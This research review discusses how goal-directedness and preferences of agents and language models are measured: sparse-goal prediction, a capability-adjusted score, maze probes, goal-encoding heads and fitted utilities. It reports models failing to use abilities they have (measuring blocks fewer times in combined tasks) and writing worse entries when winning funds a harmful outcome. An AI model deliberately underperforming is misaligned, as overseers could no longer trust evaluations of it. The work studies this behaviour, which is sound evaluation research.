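Researchers could train agents on rewards with known side costs, such as c, and show investigators only how the agents behave in layouts where those costs don't arise. The investigators would commit to a sparse goal and a value of β, then predict what the agents do in layouts with vases, longer detours and uncertain outcomes. For comparison, other teams would make predictions from the full training reward, from a copy of the old policy and from simple devices. If the sparse goal predicted nearly as well as the full reward and clearly better than the copied policy and the simple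 devices, the missing values would matter little in those layouts. The test should include layouts where rewards that fit the old behaviour lead to different behaviour, since a poor goal could easily predict well in the others.

Some failures will come from mistaken beliefs rather than missing values. For example, a robot that takes the detour may wrongly think that the short route is blocked. The researchers could let it explore that route without the vase, then put the vase back and see whether it still takes the detour.

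Brown and Young's mazes would be a good place to start, because they come with 298 agents whose training histories are known. Researchers could put a fragile object in the way, vary the length of the detour to estimate c for each agent, and use the estimates to predict the agents' choices in a second set of mazes. Accurate predictions would show that adding one number to a sparse goal can be enough to predict behaviour in new situations. If an agent's estimate kept changing from one set of mazes to the next, even though it understood the layouts, it might have no stable trade-off for a fuller utility function to describe.

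## Whether the measures work on language models

Most of the agents so far have acted in small grids, where a computer can list every state and work out the best policy. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it has too many possible replies to list. Researchers have therefore tried rougher versions of the measures or had the model act in a grid.

### A classifier for sparse training

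Xu and Rivera made an early attempt in 2024 with LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta. They couldn't draw random rewards for a model of that size, so they replaced sparse and dense rewards with two ways of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of texts. The dense version penalised the model's errors in predicting every token of a text. The sparse version penalised its errors on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens. They then used a classifier to estimate how likely it was that the training had been sparse, based on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

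Xu and Rivera trained the classifier on models fine-tuned on one set of maths problems and tested it on models fine-tuned on another. From most to least sparse, it ranked the one-token models first, then the ten-token models, then the all-token models. It got this order right even when its only examples of sparse training were ten-token models. It also labelled models trained on pairs of better and worse replies as sparse about 66% of the time, a result Xu and Rivera call tentative.

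So the classifier picked up something real about the training, but a sparse training loss seems to be poor evidence of a goal. Sparse rewards were supposed to favour far-sighted policies, but in this kind of fine-tuning, the model predicts each token with the correct earlier text already in front of it, so none of its choices affects a later reward. If every one of the N tokens is equally likely to be chosen, the two losses are also the same on average:

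E[loss on one random token] = (1/N) × Σ loss on token i

One-token training therefore has the same target model as all-token training and differs only in being noisier. The classifier may well have learned to recognise that noise. Xu and Rivera warn that it may be detecting side effects of fine-tuning, and they didn't test it on other types of model.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking for goals in internal states at all. They argue that different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a classifier that has learned one mechanism may miss the others. They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to search for cheese may represent it only as something yellow.

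They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tested whether classifiers could identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This isn't a close test of Xu and Rivera's method, which compared the activations of fine-tuned copies of a single model. Those copies started out identical, while networks trained separately can do the same job with very different weights. The objection about mechanisms would matter much more if someone wanted to use the LLaMA classifier on a different model.

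### Could the model have done better?

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. MEG gives a low score either way. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues try to separate the two by estimating what a model could achieve if it used its capabilities fully:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

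A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, whose heights are random between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks picked at random total 15 cm on average, and the two tallest total 17.5 cm. A model that can measure almost perfectly but averages only 17 cm scores (17 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.8. A less capable model that also averages 17 cm scores 1 if that is the best it could do.

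Everitt and colleagues test each ability separately to find out what the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully. For the tower task, they ask the model to estimate the height of a single block from noisy measurements, with no limit on how many it takes, and they record its errors. They then run a simulation 10,000 times, each time adding errors of this kind to the true heights and picking the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

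They used four tasks. The first was the tower task. In the second, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them between two towers so that the shorter one was as tall as possible. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes showed it an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The fourth combined all of these. In March and April 2025 they ran eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet.

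Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Both seemed to score slightly below 1 on the two tasks that involved measuring, though the gap was small enough to be chance. Several models scored 1 when they only had to think of the best arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

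The clearest sign of unused ability was that every model measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, then proceeded with a single reading of each block. A single reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, and averaging four readings would halve the error.

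Everitt and colleagues also checked whether the models were losing track in long conversations. The Gemini models usually did better when led through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, but not to the level its measuring ability allowed.

These results are good evidence that the models could do each part of the task better than they did when the parts were combined. It is less clear whether that amounts to a lack of goal-directedness. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On that account, measuring what a model can do requires assuming that it tries, and here the assumption is that it tries its hardest on the short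 subtasks. If it doesn't, the estimate of how well it would do using its full capabilities is too low, and its goal-directedness score is too high.

The models may also have been pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to keep their outputs short. A model that stops measuring early would then be trading accuracy against length, much as the robot traded a longer route against a broken vase. It could be perfectly goal-directed towards the combination of accuracy and brevity.

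All eight models are now far behind the best ones, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026. The nearest recent evidence is *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), which tested whether 18 systems understood a situation and whether they then chose the right action. Seventeen were fast systems that score a list of options in a single pass, and the other was GPT-6.1, a reasoning model. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 88.4% of 19,663 situations. In 85% of its errors, it had answered every factual question about the situation correctly.

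Li and colleagues also generated a separate set of situations in which the facts determined the right choice. Fast systems that read every fact correctly, and decided perfectly when given the facts, lost 20 to 45 percentage points of accuracy when they had to do both at once. A short program that combined the systems' own answers chose correctly at least 96% of the time. Everitt and colleagues' formula would count this as a failure to use one's capabilities. But combining several facts in a single pass may itself be an ability that these systems lack, and testing the parts separately can't reveal that.

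### A model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text picture of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They used 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with walls ranging from none (density 0) to a maze without loops (density 1). The model made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. The table gives the results by wall density, and its last two columns concern a map the researchers decoded from the model's activations.

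| Wall density | Moves optimal on the true map | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | No mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change any of the measures. This rules out some simple strategies, such as a tendency to move up or right, which would have worked well on some versions of the grid and badly on others.

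A purely behavioural score would fall as the walls got denser, but probably because mazes are harder to navigate, not because the model was less goal-directed. Arghal and colleagues also tried grids where fog hid the squares the model had not yet seen. GPT-OSS-20B did badly, and so did the much stronger GPT-5.1 Thinking, which retraced its steps for no reason and headed for known dead ends. The researchers left these grids out of the main study because they couldn't tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

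The model sometimes went for a key even when there was no door to open, which is a different kind of departure from the goal. The effect was fairly weak, since only about 3% of the model's moves on those grids were suboptimal. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Taking that route added no moves, so the choice is compatible with pursuing only the goal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the attraction to keys comes from the model's training, since keys usually mean progress in games.

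### Looking for beliefs and plans inside

Mistakes can also come from false beliefs, so Arghal and colleagues decoded the model's map of the grid. They trained a *probe*, a small network that predicts what is on each square from the model's activations. On 11-by-11 grids, it identified 75.7% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls.

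On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes were optimal moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of its failures came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the 57.9% should be compared with what chance would produce. On an open floor, two of the four moves usually bring you closer to any given square, so about half of all mistakes would be optimal on a map with the goal in a random place. In a maze, the share would be closer to a quarter. The 88% at low density is well above half, but the 37% in full mazes is not far above a quarter.

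The decoded map also predicts the model's behaviour slightly less well than the true map. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the true one. If the decoded map matched the model's internal representation of the grid, we would expect it to predict the moves better than the true map. The probe may be too crude. The fit improves if the researchers allow several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

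A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Its best result for getting all of the first five moves right was 7.3%, from activations recorded before the reasoning. Guessing each move at random would succeed 0.1% of the time, but repeating the first move would do better than random guessing because routes often go straight for several squares. These results suggest that the model has a plan, but mostly a short one.

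Being able to read something from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different position, the model's choices changed only if they replaced them in every layer at once.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, got much stronger causal evidence from programming tasks. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B a list of two to four steps to program, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, whose output encodes the next step before the model starts to write it. Three tokens ahead, they could turn this output into a correct description of the step in over 90% of cases. When they inserted it while the model was writing in another programming language, the model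 carried out the same step there about 87% of the time. (Another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones.)

The same encoding worked across two programming languages, so a goal can have a recognisable form, at least within a single model. But Sen Sharma and colleagues also argue that the model repeatedly refers back to the instructions as it writes, compares them with its output so far and computes what is left, rather than carrying the goal forward. If so, Rajcic and Søgaard are right that part of the goal is outside the network, because it is in the prompt.

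### What models say they prefer

These experiments all test a goal that the researchers supplied. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead studied what models prefer without being given a goal, and tried to recover something much closer to a full utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred.

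To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one question to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are ½, the model should choose x 84% of the time. Larger models gave more consistent answers. If preferences were random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did.

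A model may also favour whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always says "A" would look indifferent between all the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explicitly requires that two labels for the same option get the same probability before the model's choices count as stable preferences.

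Avoiding cycles only requires a consistent ranking. A utility function that can handle trade-offs must also get the sizes of the differences right. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models' estimates of what a person would pay. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers didn't fit any single utility function. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so this result doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, but it shows that models can be unreliable about amounts.

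Zhou and Ackerman (2026) make the more serious criticism in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and these utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges who couldn't see the offer compared the entries in pairs. The table shows how often they preferred the first version named in each row, excluding ties.

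| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Told to make an effort or not | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

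The average in the top row is indistinguishable from 50%. A direct request for effort clearly improved the models' work, so they had room to do better. The fitted utilities therefore predict how a model answers questions about its preferences, but not how well it works toward its stated preferences.

The preferences may still affect some behaviour. The models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so the consequences made some difference. Many of the other pairs compared two good outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and a model could prefer one without the preference being strong enough to improve its essay. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused. An investigator who uses fitted utilities to predict some behaviour will have to check them against that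 behaviour first.

### Inferring a reward from a model's text

Inverse reinforcement learning could in principle recover a reward from a language model's behavior rather than from its statements about its goals. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. For an open model, researchers don't have to estimate the policy, because they can read the probability of every token directly.

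That helps very little, because the logarithm of each token's probability is a reward that explains any model perfectly, much like Shah's copying function. To learn anything, researchers have to limit the reward to features they care about, such as whether an answer is correct or polite, and the result depends on which features they choose.

Comparing a model with its earlier self gives a more interesting reward. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to maximise a reward r, minus λ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. If the training succeeds completely, the reward for a reply satisfies

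r(reply) = λ log(P_new(reply) / P_old(reply)) + constant

with a separate constant for each prompt. If training makes one reply ten times as likely and another half as likely, the first must have earned λ ln 20, or about 3λ, more than the second. This tells us which replies the training favoured, which could be useful to an auditor. But the formula gives some reward for any pair of models, so it can't show that the new model has a goal.

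Amin and Singh showed that experiments that change the environment can identify an agent's goal in theory, but this works only if the agent sees its whole situation, maximises utility and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models, so they looked for goals and beliefs inside the model instead.

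### Obstacles that more computing would not remove

Part of the difficulty is the number of possible replies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, so no computer can calculate the soft-optimal policy that MEG needs by going through them all. Researchers can avoid this by choosing coarser actions. In the mazes of Arghal and colleagues, the model chooses among four moves on a grid of at most 225 squares, so an ordinary laptop could calculate its MEG for reaching the goal. Running the models is affordable too. Li and colleagues paid $642 to run GPT-6.1 on their whole set of more than 65,000 test records.

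The conceptual obstacles are harder to overcome. An investigator has to decide whether to measure the network alone or the network together with its prompt, since the same network will look for palindromes in one conversation and for the exit of a maze in the next. They also need a way to tell ability from effort, and neither testing subtasks separately nor decoding the network's beliefs has fully provided one.

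None of these experiments compares a goal with the most obvious device, imitation of text, either. Language models first learn to continue text as its authors would have, so "it writes what usually comes next in texts like this" is a serious alternative to "it wants to reach the goal". The two descriptions usually agree, because people in stories and games also head for the exit. The key is one of the few cases where they differ, and imitation seems to explain the model's detours there better. A proper agent-or-device test would calculate the probability of every move under both hypotheses, perhaps using a model trained only to predict text as the device.

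Researchers could also test the score of Everitt and colleagues on models whose differences are known in advance. They could fine-tune copies of one model so that some are worse at measuring blocks, while others measure as well as before but get a small penalty for each measurement. If the score works as intended, it should stay high for the first group and fall for the second. Researchers could then see whether it predicts how thoroughly the same copies check their work in a different task, such as fixing a program. If it doesn't, the score probably reflects behavior specific to stacking blocks more than a general trait of the model.
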